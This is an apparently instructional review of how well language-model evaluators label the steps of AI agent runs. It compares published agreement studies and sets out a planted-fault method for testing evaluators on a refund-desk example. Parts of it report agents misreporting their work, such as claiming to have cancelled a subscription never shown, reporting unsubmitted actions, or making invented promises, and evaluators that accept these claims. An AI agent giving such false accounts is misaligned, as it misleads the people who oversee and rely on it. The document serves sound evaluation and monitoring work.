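### What to fix before the first run

Someone should write down the following choices before scoring any runs, because changing them later makes old and new scores hard to compare.

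| Choice | Reason to fix it |
|---|---|
| Policy and unwritten conventions to include | Missing business knowledge was the main cause of GUIDE's 39 wrong verdicts |
| Subgoals, checked by a person | A different list changes the score even if the run is the same |
| Source of each piece of evidence | Evaluators may otherwise accept the agent's claims as facts |
| Whether later steps may affect a label | The unchecked refund may be right or wrong depending on this rule |
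| Limit on lookups, and what happens at the limit | SeekJudge has to conclude after eight rounds, even if evidence is missing |
| Model version, reasoning effort, sampling and image settings | Changing only the screenshots altered 5–7% of Sun and colleagues' verdicts |

The output needs a fixed format too. For step 4 of the refund run, a complete entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
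| Step | 4 |
| Evidence | Items 2 and 3 |
| Reason | The policy requires an eligibility check, and no earlier call ran one |
| Enough evidence | Yes |
| Subgoal | Issue the refund |
| Subgoal completed | Yes |
| Policy followed | No |
| Label | Wrong |

The evidence and reason come before the label so that the model has to examine the step before committing to an answer. GUIDE's output format also requires this order.

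A program should check that the cited items exist, that every step has exactly one entry, and that each field contains an allowed value. If an entry fails the check, the program can run the evaluator again, as GUIDE does up to ten times when it can't parse an answer. Any step that still has no valid entry should count as unscored, because treating it as correct would make the agent look better whenever the evaluator failed.

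## How well evaluators agree with human step labels

Before relying on an evaluator's labels, the shop will want to know how often a person would give the same ones. The table lists five studies that compared evaluators with people on single steps. CUAStepBench, in the third row, is the set of labelled desktop, web and phone runs that Wan and colleagues built to test SeekJudge.

| Study | Human labels | Evaluators | Best result |
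|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues (2026) | 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs | 20 models | 81.6% of steps labelled as people labelled them |
| Wang and colleagues (2026) | 67,264 labels on 305 desktop tasks | Three GPT-5.6 models | Macro-F1 of 94.3 for completion, 74.7 for progress and 61.9 for feasibility |
| Wan and colleagues (2026), CUAStepBench | 5,634 steps from 278 runs | SeekJudge and two other evaluators, with various models | F1 of 45.7 on error steps |
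| Pisupati and colleagues (2026) | Reviews of 1,131 flags in 225 runs | GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B | About 88% of flags on the right step, about 65% also with the right reason |
| *CUARewardBench* (2025) | 346 key steps from desktop runs | Seven open models | 67.9% of steps judged correctly |

These results use different measures, so they don't show how the evaluators rank. Other papers report kappas near 0.9 between evaluators and people, which seems to conflict with an F1 of 45.7. Much of this apparent conflict comes from how common errors are, which cases the researchers kept, and what they asked the evaluator.

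### Always giving the same answer

Fan and colleagues gave 20 models the same instructions and the same runs from five agents attempting 200 tasks. Gemini 3 Flash Preview did best, at 81.6% with extended reasoning and 78.3% without. The three versions of GPT-5.2 scored between 70.1% and 74.8%. The 11 open-source models ranged from 35.3% for LLaMA-3.2-3B to 68.5% for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters.

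The top score is close to the 84% that annotators working without suggestions reached on a sample of these runs. The original experts saw suggestions from three models other than Gemini, so anchoring is unlikely to have raised Gemini's score much.

Most of the other scores are less impressive when compared with a simple baseline. Judging by the published label shares, people marked about 63% of all steps as correct, so an evaluator that called every step correct would score about 63%. Eight of the 20 models scored lower than that. The next table makes the same comparison for each type of task. Its second column gives the approximate score for always choosing the most common label, which is "wrong" for GAIA and "correct" for the rest.

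| Tasks | Always the most common label | Gemini with reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions answered from Wikipedia) | 53% | 75.8% | 23 points |
| GAIA (web research) | 52% | 79.7% | 27 points |
| BFCL (conversations with many tool calls) | 77% | 81.8% | 5 points |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 66% | 83.4% | 17 points |

Gemini's raw accuracy is higher on the two sets of tool tasks than on the two sets of questions. But on BFCL it scores only about 5 points above giving the same answer every time, because agents made few mistakes there. Only three of the 20 models beat that baseline on BFCL, one of them by about a point.

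Fan and colleagues broke down the errors of Gemini and the best Qwen3 model. Both often mistook neutral steps, the hardest kind to label, for correct ones, but people marked only about 5% of steps as neutral. Even if Gemini had mislabeled all of them, they would account for only 5 of its 18 percentage points of disagreement with people. At least 13 points must come from steps that people marked as correct or wrong, so dropping the neutral label wouldn't remove most of the disagreement.

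Extended reasoning helped some models but not others. It raised Qwen3-8B's score from 57.1% to 63.2%, but the chat version of GPT-5.2 beat the reasoning version by almost 4 points. Training on human labels may help more. When Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of the runs and rewarded it for matching the labels, its accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. However, each task has five runs, so unless they kept all five in the same set, the model may have been trained on other runs of the tasks it was tested on.

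### Four questions about the same step

Wang and colleagues asked four questions about each step, and their results show which kinds evaluators answer well. The scores below are macro-F1, with the evaluators at maximum reasoning effort. The human scores compare annotators' labels with those of reviewers who labelled the same runs independently.

| Question | People | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
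|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal was the agent working toward? | 98.4 | 97.0 | 97.6 | 97.7 |
| Was that subgoal still feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 | 62.0 | 58.9 |
| Did the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 | 69.2 | 52.8 |
| Did the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 93.3 |

All three models, including Luna, the cheapest, come close to people on the first and last questions. Results on progress vary much more between models, and none of the three does well on feasibility.

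Feasibility scores are especially weak given how few subgoals were infeasible. An evaluator that labelled every subgoal feasible would get a macro-F1 of about 46. If the scored steps have the same mix as all the steps (people labelled 15.3% infeasible and Sol labelled 5.1%), Sol's macro-F1 of 61.9 implies that it caught only about a fifth of the infeasible cases and that about 60% of its "infeasible" labels were right. Sol therefore missed infeasible cases more often than it raised false alarms.

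The later scores in the table also leave out some steps. Wang and colleagues scored feasibility only where the evaluator had picked the right subgoals, progress only where feasibility was also right, and completion only where progress was right too. If the evaluator wrongly marked the refund in step 4 as making no progress, its progress score would drop. Its answer about completion would almost certainly be wrong as well, but it wouldn't count toward the completion score.

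The 94.3 for completion therefore covers only steps on which Sol had already answered three questions correctly. Each model is also scored on a slightly different set of steps, so small differences in the lower rows of the table may not mean much.

Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in a separate comparison, which checked at the end of each run whether the evaluator and the annotators agreed on which subgoals the agent had completed. Sol agreed on 94.1% of subgoals and the reviewers on 95.6%. Always answering "completed" would be right for about 65%. So Sol seems to be nearly as good as a person at recognising completed subgoals, at least on desktop tasks with a carefully checked list.

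### When most steps are fine

Errors are much rarer in CUAStepBench, where only about 500 of the 5,634 labelled steps are wrong. Wan and colleagues therefore report precision, recall and F1 on error steps instead of accuracy.

We can see why by rounding the numbers to 5,000 steps with 500 errors. SeekJudge-9B, the small model they trained, has a recall of 33.1% and a precision of 44.5%. It would find about 166 of the 500 errors and miss 334. At that precision, it would flag about 372 steps, and 206 of those flags would be false alarms. It would therefore be wrong on 206 + 334 = 540 steps, for an accuracy of 89.2%, slightly below the 90% an evaluator would get by calling every step correct.

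The table adds two other evaluators from the same test. All counts are for the rounded example.

| Evaluator | Errors found | False alarms | Errors missed | Accuracy | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every step correct | 0 | 0 | 500 | 90.0% | 0 | 0 |
| CUAJudge with Qwen3-VL-8B | 63 | 31 | 437 | 90.6% | 21.2 | 0.19 |
| SeekJudge-9B | 166 | 206 | 334 | 89.2% | 38.0 | 0.32 |
| SeekJudge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 226 | 285 | 89.8% | 45.7 | 0.40 |

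CUAJudge has the highest accuracy but finds only one in eight errors. An evaluator that flags steps is more accurate than one that flags nothing only if more than half of its flags are right, because each error it finds adds one correct label and each false alarm removes one.

SeekJudge-9B could still be useful to the shop. Almost half of the 372 steps it flagged would be real errors, compared with one in ten steps picked at random. But the shop couldn't treat the unflagged steps as safe, because they would include two-thirds of the errors.

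Results will probably be better on ordinary runs, for three reasons. Wan and colleagues ran an earlier version of SeekJudge on the candidate runs and kept those that it did not confidently classify as successes or failures. They also removed runs whose errors repeated a cause already covered, which probably cut the number of common mistakes. Some of the false alarms may come from different definitions of an error, because SeekJudge counts meaningless repetition, while the human labelers counted only steps that did actual harm.

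It is unclear how much these choices matter for steps, partly because there is no score for a second person labelling the same steps. If a second person reached an F1 of only about 60, 45.7 would be fairly good.

### Are steps harder to judge than runs?

The version of SeekJudge that scored 45.7 on error steps scored 74.9 on whole runs. The run score measures how well the evaluator recognises successes, which make up about half of the runs, while the step score measures how well it recognises errors, which make up about a tenth of the steps. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that judging steps is much harder.

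An evaluator that passed every run would get an F1 of about 69, while one that flagged every step would get about 18. Against those baselines, the step result is more impressive than the run result. Kappa, which puts both on a similar scale, is roughly 0.35 for runs and 0.40 for steps when calculated from the published precision and recall. For SeekJudge-9B the order is reversed, with about 0.41 for runs and 0.32 for steps.

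*CUARewardBench* gives clearer evidence that steps are harder to judge than whole runs. Its categories are nearly balanced, with 139 successful and 133 failed runs, and 182 good and 164 bad steps. The best evaluator, GLM-4.5V, an open model with 106 billion parameters, judged 82.0% of runs correctly but only 67.9% of steps, with a different prompt for each. With the same prompt for both, it judged 80.1% of runs and 66.9% of steps correctly. The kappas for its best scores would be about 0.64 for runs and 0.34 for steps.

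However, both test sets contain deliberately difficult cases. Wan and colleagues selected runs whose outcome was unclear, which most directly lowers evaluators' results on runs. For *CUARewardBench*, annotators looked for bad actions that seemed reasonable and good actions that weren't obvious, which lowers evaluators' results on steps. They mostly left out redundant actions, so the 67.9% figure covers few of the steps that are closest to neutral. To measure how much harder steps are to judge than runs, people would have to label both the run and every step in a random sample of runs.

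Among the models that Fan and colleagues tested, those that judged final outcomes more accurately also tended to judge steps more accurately, with a correlation of 0.81. But some models with similar outcome accuracy, around 57%, differed markedly on steps. The shop could use outcome accuracy to shortlist evaluators, but it would still need to test them on steps.

### Missing errors and raising false alarms

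Evaluators often give agents too much credit. Both models whose results Fan and colleagues broke down used the "correct" label too often, the weaker model more so. Sol overestimated what was feasible. GLM-4.5V approved 89.0% of the good steps in *CUARewardBench* but recognised only 44.5% of the bad ones.

The prompt can change this. GLM-4.5V's figures above come from a prompt that showed the run only up to the step being judged. With another prompt, which showed the whole run and asked about redundant steps and the first error, it approved 66.1% of good steps and recognised 67.7% of bad ones. Its overall accuracy hardly changed.

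The shop's choice between these prompts would depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Missing a bad refund might cost $80, while a false alarm might take a few minutes of someone's time. The prompt that catches more bad steps would probably be better for reviewing finished refunds, and the other might be better for routine lookups.

Another option is to let the evaluator abstain, which made the labels in *CUARewardBench* more reliable but left more than half the steps unlabelled. The paper combined three votes, from two models and two prompts, and accepted a label only if all three agreed. The published rates imply that this method labelled about 156 of the 346 steps and that about 83% of those labels were right. It recognised only about 40 of the 164 bad steps.

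### Right step, wrong reason

An evaluator can flag the right step but give the wrong reason. Pisupati and colleagues report that their strongest evaluator put about 88% of its flags on the right step and gave the right reason for about 65%. The percentages calculated from their published counts are slightly lower.

| Evaluator | Flags | On the right step | Right step and right reason | Real errors flagged |
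|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 87% | 60% | 216 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 84% | 58% | 362 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 59% | 35% | 266 |

In about a quarter of their flags, the two better evaluators identified the right step but gave an inadequate reason. This matters if developers use the critiques to decide what to fix, though it may not if the shop only wants to count errors.

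People reviewed only flagged steps, so the table can't be used to calculate any evaluator's recall, but it does put an upper limit on Qwen3's. All three evaluators saw the same steps, and GPT-OSS-120B found 362 real errors at high effort, so there were at least that many to find. If people reviewed every flag, Qwen3 found at most 216, which means its recall was at most 60%. Qwen3 was slightly more precise, but it flagged far fewer steps.

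More reasoning helped GPT-OSS-120B. At high effort, it raised slightly fewer flags than at low effort but found 96 more real errors. The share of its flags that were on steps people considered faultless dropped from 41% to 16%.

Which evaluator did better also depended on the task. In customer support, Qwen3's critiques were fully right 63% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort. In coding, Qwen3 dropped to 43%, while GPT-OSS-120B was at 60%. The coding figures rest on only about 50 flags per evaluator, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but a result for coding agents may not apply to customer support agents.

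Pisupati and colleagues found no significant sign that evaluators go easy on agents built from a related model. They compared how often evaluators flagged agents from their own model family and from the other family. The comparison covers only two families and can't separate leniency from real differences in how many mistakes the agents made.

### Why some papers report kappas near 0.9

*SkillForgeBench* and *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* both report kappas near 0.9 between evaluators and people. Even if those figures are correct, the shop may learn little from them about how an evaluator would label every step of a refund.

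The most important difference is probably what the evaluator is asked to judge. An evaluator given explicit criteria or a list of reference subgoals has to decide whether each condition is met, but doesn't have to work out what the conditions should be. Wang and colleagues found that Sol almost matched people when judging completed subgoals but not when judging progress, which shows how much this difference can matter.

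Agreement also depends on whether people label steps or subgoals. If the support agent looks up an order three times before issuing a refund, someone labelling steps has to decide whether each lookup was useful, while someone labelling subgoals only has to decide whether the agent found the order. Disagreements about individual lookups then don't affect the score. Because a subgoal covers several steps, one clear piece of evidence from any of them can also settle its label.

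Case selection affects scores even when the evaluator and the question stay the same. SeekJudge-9B's AUROC for whole runs was 0.935 on AgentRewardBench, whose web runs Wan and colleagues hadn't selected, and 0.808 on CUAStepBench, where they had kept the unclear ones. These sets also contain different kinds of software, so selection may not explain all of the difference. Hard cases are useful for comparing evaluators, which tend to score similarly on easy ones, but the scores are too low to use as estimates for ordinary work.

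*LiveMCP-101* (2025), a benchmark of tasks that require several tools, compared evaluators with people on both results and trajectories. Agreement was lower for trajectories. The agents and tasks were the same in both cases, which makes the comparison useful, and the finding fits the general pattern that it is harder to judge how an agent worked than what it produced.

*ToolPRMBench* (2026) instead gives the evaluator the history of a run and two possible next actions, one correct and one plausible but wrong. Guessing would be right half the time, however common errors are in real runs. Several language models check the test cases, so a high score would mean agreement with labels that models had approved. The test suits an evaluator that chooses between actions, but the shop can't use it to estimate how many false alarms to expect in a finished run.

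### Does the state settle the label?

Evaluators may agree with people when the environment's state determines the label, and disagree when the label depends on what else the agent could have done. That would explain these results, and it would let the shop predict which labels to trust without testing each one.

Wang and colleagues' results are the best evidence for it, because the same evaluator answered different questions about the same runs. Sol was about 3 points behind people at judging whether a subgoal was complete, which the screen usually shows. It was about 30 points behind at judging whether a subgoal was still feasible, which depends on actions that the agent may never have tried. Ambiguity in the question can't explain most of that gap, since people agreed with each other fairly well.

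Progress fits this pattern less well. The annotators' instructions define it as an observable change that advances the subgoal, so the environment's state should be enough to decide many of the labels. Yet Sol was 19 points behind people and Luna was 41 points behind. Some cases need judgement, but there would have to be many to explain gaps that large.

Even when the environment's state is enough to determine the correct label, the evaluator may fail to infer it. Sol was much worse at judging completion without reasoning than with it, although it had the same screenshots. In *AJ-Bench*, evaluators with live access to the environment had similar trouble.

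The errors that GLM-4.5V made when judging whole runs also suggest that missing evidence is rarely the main problem. Of the 53 errors that *CUARewardBench* examined, 19 came from faulty reasoning, 16 from misreading a screenshot, 9 from misunderstanding an action and 8 from not knowing the software. Only one happened because the screenshots didn't show the necessary information, which was the file size of an image the agent had compressed.

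Some labels are also easy for reasons that have little to do with the environment's state. Sol scored 97.0 on identifying which subgoal the agent was working toward, although the state doesn't include the agent's intentions. The rule that a step can target only the current subgoal or the next one probably helps a lot.

The explanation seems partly right but too simple. Evaluators agree most with human labels when the written criterion leaves little room for interpretation, the evaluator can see the relevant evidence, and the model is strong enough to check that evidence against the criterion. The clearest support for this comes from a single family of models on desktop tasks, so the pattern may differ for other evaluators.

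The explanation doesn't cover the unchecked refund. The state doesn't determine that step's label, but the evaluator doesn't have to weigh alternatives either. It only has to compare the policy with the list of calls. That should be easier than judging feasibility, but the headline figures can't confirm it because they combine skipped requirements with misread outputs, wrong clicks and pointless repetition. The shop therefore can't tell from an accuracy of 81.6% or an F1 of 45.7 how often an evaluator would catch step 4.

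## Testing the evaluator with planted faults

The shop can find out how often an evaluator would catch an unchecked refund by creating some on purpose. It takes runs it knows are correct, changes one step in each, and sees whether the evaluator flags the result. This needs no human labels, because the shop knows what each fault is and where it is. Programmers have checked their test suites in a similar way since the 1970s and call it mutation testing.

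### Planting one fault

Suppose the support agent had made its run correct by checking eligibility before refunding the $80. To plant an unchecked refund, the shop deletes the call that checks eligibility and replays the other calls in a fresh copy of the environment. The correct run is called the faulty run's clean parent. The copy must allow the mistake, so Mohammadi's simulated support desk pays refunds even if nobody has checked eligibility.

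Replaying the calls keeps the tool outputs accurate. If the shop changed the refund from $80 to $60 but kept the old response, "Refunded $80", the evaluator could flag the mismatch between the call and the response without noticing that the amount was wrong. A real run wouldn't normally contain that mismatch.

A replay doesn't change what the agent wrote, though, and that text can also reveal the fault. In 75 of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the agent refunds the full price of an order that has a restocking fee but still tells the customer the lower amount. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted faults in the runs of agents that work with health records, and updated the final answer whenever it mentioned a value the fault had changed.

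### Paired discrimination

The evaluator judges each faulty run and its clean parent, and paired discrimination (Δ) measures how much more often it flags the faulty one:

Δ = (F − P) / n

Here n is the number of pairs, F is the number in which the evaluator flags only the faulty run, and P is the number in which it flags only the parent. This equals the recall minus the flag rate on the parents.

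In an invented example with 50 pairs, the evaluator flags both runs in 15 pairs, only the faulty run in 20, only the parent in 5, and neither in 10. Its recall is 70% (35 of 50), but it also flags 40% of the parents (20 of 50). Δ is (20 − 5) / 50, or +0.30. An evaluator that flagged every run would have a recall of 100% and a Δ of 0.

The evaluator should judge the two runs in separate calls. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) do this in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* because a monitor in real use never sees a labelled pair. The one difference between the runs would be easy to spot if the evaluator saw them side by side.

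### Six faults at a support desk

Mohammadi's support desk works much like the shop's. A script produces 100 correct runs, including full refunds, refunds with a restocking fee, and four kinds of request that the agent must pass on to a person. Another program plants six kinds of fault, 50 of each, bringing the total to 400 runs.

The table compares two evaluators that use the same model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. One reads only the customer's request and the agent's reply. The other reads every step and is told to check each one. Both give one verdict per run. Δ covers the 251 faults whose clean parents were among the 100 correct runs.

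| Planted fault | Changes the reply? | Reply-only recall | Reply-only Δ | Step-checking recall | Step-checking Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunds more than the authorised amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
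| Stops before finishing the task | Yes | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

The evaluator that never sees the steps had a recall of 74% on unchecked refunds, but this only shows how often it flags replies of that kind. The faulty run's reply is identical to its clean parent's, so the evaluator got the same input twice and gave the same verdict twice. Among correct runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full-price refunds, 10 of 17 refunds with a fee, 10 of 16 refusals to refund an order twice, and none of the other 50. Recall is so high for skipped checks and wrong amounts because these faults occur only in refund cases.

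This is also why each fault has to be compared with its own parent. The reply-only evaluator flagged 33% of all the correct runs. Subtracting that from 74% would make it look fairly good at detecting unchecked refunds, when it can't detect them at all.

The step-checking evaluator caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and flagged none of the 100 correct runs. These faults include 50 unchecked refunds, so the result is more direct evidence about step 4 than the general agreement figures are. However, the evaluator's prompt lists the six kinds of fault and gives refunding without confirming eligibility as an example. An evaluator that was not told which faults to look for might do worse.

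A third evaluator, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, had the same instructions and flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its recall was 99%, and its F1 of 0.85 looks good only because three-quarters of the runs were faulty. Its Δ was −0.01. Size alone probably doesn't explain the low Δ, since Qwen3 8B reached +0.67 in Ghafouri's tests.

A program with eight fixed rules also caught every unchecked refund, with no false alarms on the correct runs, but it missed every repeated lookup and every invented promise. Mohammadi later tried a rule that required the exact order of calls in the script. This rule caught all the repeated lookups, but when a language model replaced the scripted agent, it also flagged 27 of 47 runs that the original rules had passed.

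### Promises nobody kept

The step-checking evaluator missed 41 of the 50 invented promises. Each promise was one of four fixed sentences. The evaluator flagged the sentence offering a €10 voucher as an apology all 8 times it appeared, but flagged the other three sentences only once in 42 runs. In one run, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the run. The evaluator checked every step and judged, with a confidence of 0.92, that the agent had followed the procedure.

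A keyword search found that at least 39 of the evaluator's 41 explanations discussed the reply, and at least 11 mentioned the invented promise and accepted it.

Ghafouri found something similar when agents misreported a value from a patient's record. Evaluators that could see the record caught only about half of these faults. Of 40 "safe" verdicts reviewed, 9 had explanations stating that the reported value contradicted the record. The shop may therefore do better by asking the evaluator separately whether the tool outputs support each claim in the reply, although neither study tested this.

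### What the evaluator sees and what it is asked

The two 14-billion-parameter evaluators differ in both their evidence and their instructions, so the table of faults can't show which of the two matters. Mohammadi therefore tested all four combinations of evidence and instructions, and published predictions before running the experiment. The experiment used all 300 pairs and ran the model on newer software, which changed some of the reply-only verdicts.

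| Evaluator sees | Evaluator's task | Flags on 141 correct runs | Δ, reply unchanged | Δ, reply changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | +0.46 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | +0.49 |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.60 |
| Every step | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.53 |

Telling the evaluator to check steps it can't see doesn't help it detect faults that leave the reply unchanged. Showing it the steps lets it detect most of the faults, even when its task is only to judge the reply. In that setup, it flagged all 100 refunds that lacked the check or had the wrong amount, 32 of the 50 requests for an invented product, and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups.

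Seeing the steps was enough for the unchecked refund. The instruction to check each step mattered for faults that didn't directly affect the payment. When the reply changed, the differences between the combinations were small enough to be due to chance.

### Other agents and stronger models

Mohammadi's results come from one simulated support desk and two small models released in 2024. Ghafouri's test covers more models and a different kind of work. It starts from 193 correct runs on a simulated health-record system and adds 416 faults of eight types, such as using the wrong patient's record, multiplying a dose by ten, or skipping a required laboratory check. The table shows averages across six open models, all instructed to examine each step.

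| Evaluator sees | Δ, answer unchanged | Δ, answer changed | Flags on correct runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus tool calls | +0.46 | +0.16 | 39% |
| The same, plus the system's responses | +0.81 | +0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | +0.81 | +0.59 | 6% |

Seeing the tool calls helps, but the evaluators still flag many correct runs until they can also see the system's responses. Showing them the agent's reasoning gives no overall improvement, and it lowers Δ for misreported values by 0.18. That fits the earlier evidence that evaluators rely too much on the agent's own account.

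Ghafouri also made 60 harmless edits, such as changing the order of the fields in a request. These edits hardly changed the results, so the evaluators weren't just reacting to signs of editing.

Skipped laboratory checks are the closest match to the unchecked refund. The benchmark's own grader passed all 38 runs with this fault, while the evaluators flagged 95% of them on average. But Ghafouri puts Δ for faults with missing steps at no more than 0.74, which implies that the evaluators also flagged at least a fifth of these runs' clean parents, compared with only 6% of correct runs overall. A shop could easily miss this if it measured only one false-alarm rate for all its tasks.

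*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 637 pairs of runs by personal assistants. Its evaluator, Sauron, looks up evidence in both the environment's final state and the record of the run, then checks each claim against its source before using it. The other evaluators in the table already existed.

| Evaluator | Flags on faulty runs | Flags on clean runs | Δ |
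|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | +0.95 |
| Autorubric with the full record | 84% | 13% | +0.71 |
| Gandalf with the final state and full record | 74% | 7% | +0.67 |
| Autorubric with the agent's response only | 51% | 68% | −0.17 |

The evaluators' scores differ most when the agent's claims conflict with the state. On these faults, Sauron scores +0.90, Gandalf −0.27 and Autorubric −0.94, even though Autorubric has the full record. Autorubric's score means it flagged nearly every clean run and almost no faulty ones. An evaluator that couldn't tell the runs apart would score about 0, so something in the runs must have misled Autorubric. Sanayei and colleagues built both Sauron and the test, so an independent test might show a smaller lead for Sauron.

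*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker results for evaluators of agents that research a question and write a report. A language model planted the faults and people confirmed them, but the researchers left the surrounding tool outputs unchanged instead of replaying the run. Each of 14 evaluators scored the original and the faulty version separately, and succeeded if it scored the original higher. The best success rates were 45.7% for faults in reasoning, 54.5% for faults in tool use and 47.5% for faults in the final report.

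These rates can be lower than guessing would give because a tie counts as a failure. An evaluator that gave both versions four out of five would score 0%. One fault may barely affect the overall score of a long run, which could explain why scoring smaller parts helped. On reasoning faults, GPT-5.4 went from 37.1% when it scored whole runs to 55.7% when it scored individual steps, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 24.1% to 55.4%.

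*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes nine ways to damage an agent's run. They include corrupting an argument, inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist, and padding the run with repeated steps to test whether the evaluator prefers longer runs. The paper reports no results for agent runs, only for written answers in four languages, judged by one small model. That model chose a padded answer over the shorter original in 7.5% of English comparisons and 25% of Hindi ones.

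### When faults are rare

Three-quarters of Mohammadi's runs are faulty, which is probably a much higher share than a shop would see. Suppose that 5% of a shop's 1,000 runs, or 50, are faulty. With a recall of 85.7%, the step-checking evaluator would catch about 43 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, the top of its confidence interval, it would also raise about 34 false alarms among the 950 correct runs, so its precision would be only about 0.55.

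So if an evaluator raises no false alarms on 100 correct runs, almost half of its flags could still be wrong. For the same calculation to give a precision of 0.90, the evaluator would have to judge about 735 correct runs without a false alarm.

Δ doesn't capture this, because it gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed fault. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B both had a Δ of +0.81 in Ghafouri's tests, but Gemma flagged 3% of correct runs and Qwen 5%. If 5% of runs were faulty, about 60% of Gemma's flags would be correct, compared with just under half of Qwen's. If only 1% were faulty, only about a quarter of even the best evaluator's flags would be correct.

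### Are planted faults like real ones?

An evaluator that finds planted faults may still miss the faults agents actually make. Mohammadi tested this with 60 runs in which Qwen2.5 14B was the agent. The fixed rules and a check of the outcome identified 13 faulty runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking evaluator flagged only 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops.

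The difference seems to come from how the runs ended. In a planted early stop, the agent says it is looking into the request and will get back to the customer. In the seven natural early stops that the evaluator missed, the agent looked up the order and then gave an answer that sounded final.

The reply-only evaluator flagged 11 of the 13 faulty runs, but also 18 of the 47 that the rules had passed. The step-checking evaluator flagged 4 of those 47. The reply-only evaluator's flag rate was 46 percentage points higher on faulty runs than on passed ones, compared with 38 points for the step-checking evaluator, so the large advantage of checking the steps disappeared. With only 13 faulty runs, this may be chance. The same model was both agent and evaluator, and the rules can't detect repeated lookups or invented promises. The four passed runs that the step-checking evaluator flagged each contained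 a repeated call, so some of those flags may have been right.

Some of the faults that researchers plant also occur in natural runs. In a quarter of Ghafouri's 1,260 unmodified runs, the agent broke at least one rule, most often by omitting a laboratory check, placing an incorrect order, or reporting an action it never submitted. Nine of the 587 runs that passed the benchmark's grader were corrupt successes, in which the agent was right to place no order but never looked up the result that justified that decision.

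Sanayei and colleagues also tested Sauron on natural runs. It reached an F1 of 0.96 when people had written specific criteria for each task. When it had to look for 21 general categories of error in other agents' runs, its average F1, weighted by how common each category was, fell to 0.53 for web research and 0.68 for coding. Sauron also had no access to the environment's state in the general test. Its accuracy may therefore depend as much on how specific the question is as on whether the fault is planted or natural.

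Planted faults are still a good way to rule out an evaluator. If it can't catch a simple unchecked refund, the shop has little reason to expect it to catch a more complicated one. Passing is weaker evidence that an evaluator works, because a planted run contains a single fault, while in a real run one mistake often leads to others.

### A test the shop could run

1. Collect correct runs from every kind of request, including those where the agent should refuse. Have a program and a person check them, because a hidden fault in a clean parent would make a correct flag look like a false alarm.
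2. List the faults that would cost the most, and add any that the agent has made in real runs. Write several versions of each, especially for false statements in the reply.
3. Plant one fault in each copy and replay it in a test environment. Update later messages that mention a changed value, and confirm that the copy contains only the intended fault.
4. Record whether each fault changes anything the evaluator can see. If it doesn't, the evaluator needs different evidence before the test can say anything about its ability.
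5. Make some harmless edits too, such as swapping two lookups whose order doesn't matter.
6. Run the evaluator on every faulty run, clean parent and harmless edit in separate calls and random order. Use the prompt and evidence that it will have in real use.
7. For each fault, report the number of pairs, the recall, the flag rate on the parents and Δ. If the evaluator catches 50 out of 50, its true recall could still be as low as 93%.
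8. Estimate how common faults are in real runs and calculate the precision, using the upper end of the confidence interval for the false-alarm rate.
9. Have people label a random sample of real runs, including ones that the evaluator didn't flag. If it misses a kind of fault that the test didn't cover, plant that fault in the next round.

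## Finding the step where a failure began

When the shop plants a fault, it knows which step went wrong. With a real failure it has to find out, and there may be several reasonable answers. Suppose a customer has two orders and asks for a refund on the $80 one, which isn't eligible:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent opens the customer's account before verifying who they are, which the policy forbids |
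| 2 | It verifies the customer, who passes |
| 3 | It runs the eligibility check on the other order, and the tool returns "eligible" |
| 4 | It refunds the $80 |
| 5 | It tells the customer that the refund is on its way |
| 6 | It closes the case, and the system responds "Refund issued on ineligible order" |

The first wrong step is step 1, but the run would have failed even without that error. Correcting step 3 would probably have saved the run, because the agent would have learned that the order wasn't eligible. The failure becomes visible only at step 6. To prevent bad refunds, the shop needs to know about step 3. An evaluator that correctly reports the first error would point the shop to step 1, and an alarm that reacts to error messages would point it to step 6.

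### The first wrong step

Fan and colleagues measure first-error accuracy, the share of runs in which the evaluator's first −1 falls on the same step as the first −1 in the human labels. A run with no −1 in either set also counts as correct. Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning scored highest, at 65.8%, although it matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps.

The two measures can also rank evaluators differently. Without reasoning, Gemini came second of 20 models on step accuracy but ninth at finding the first error, with a score of 55.0%. Choosing an evaluator by step accuracy could therefore mean getting one that is fairly poor at locating errors.

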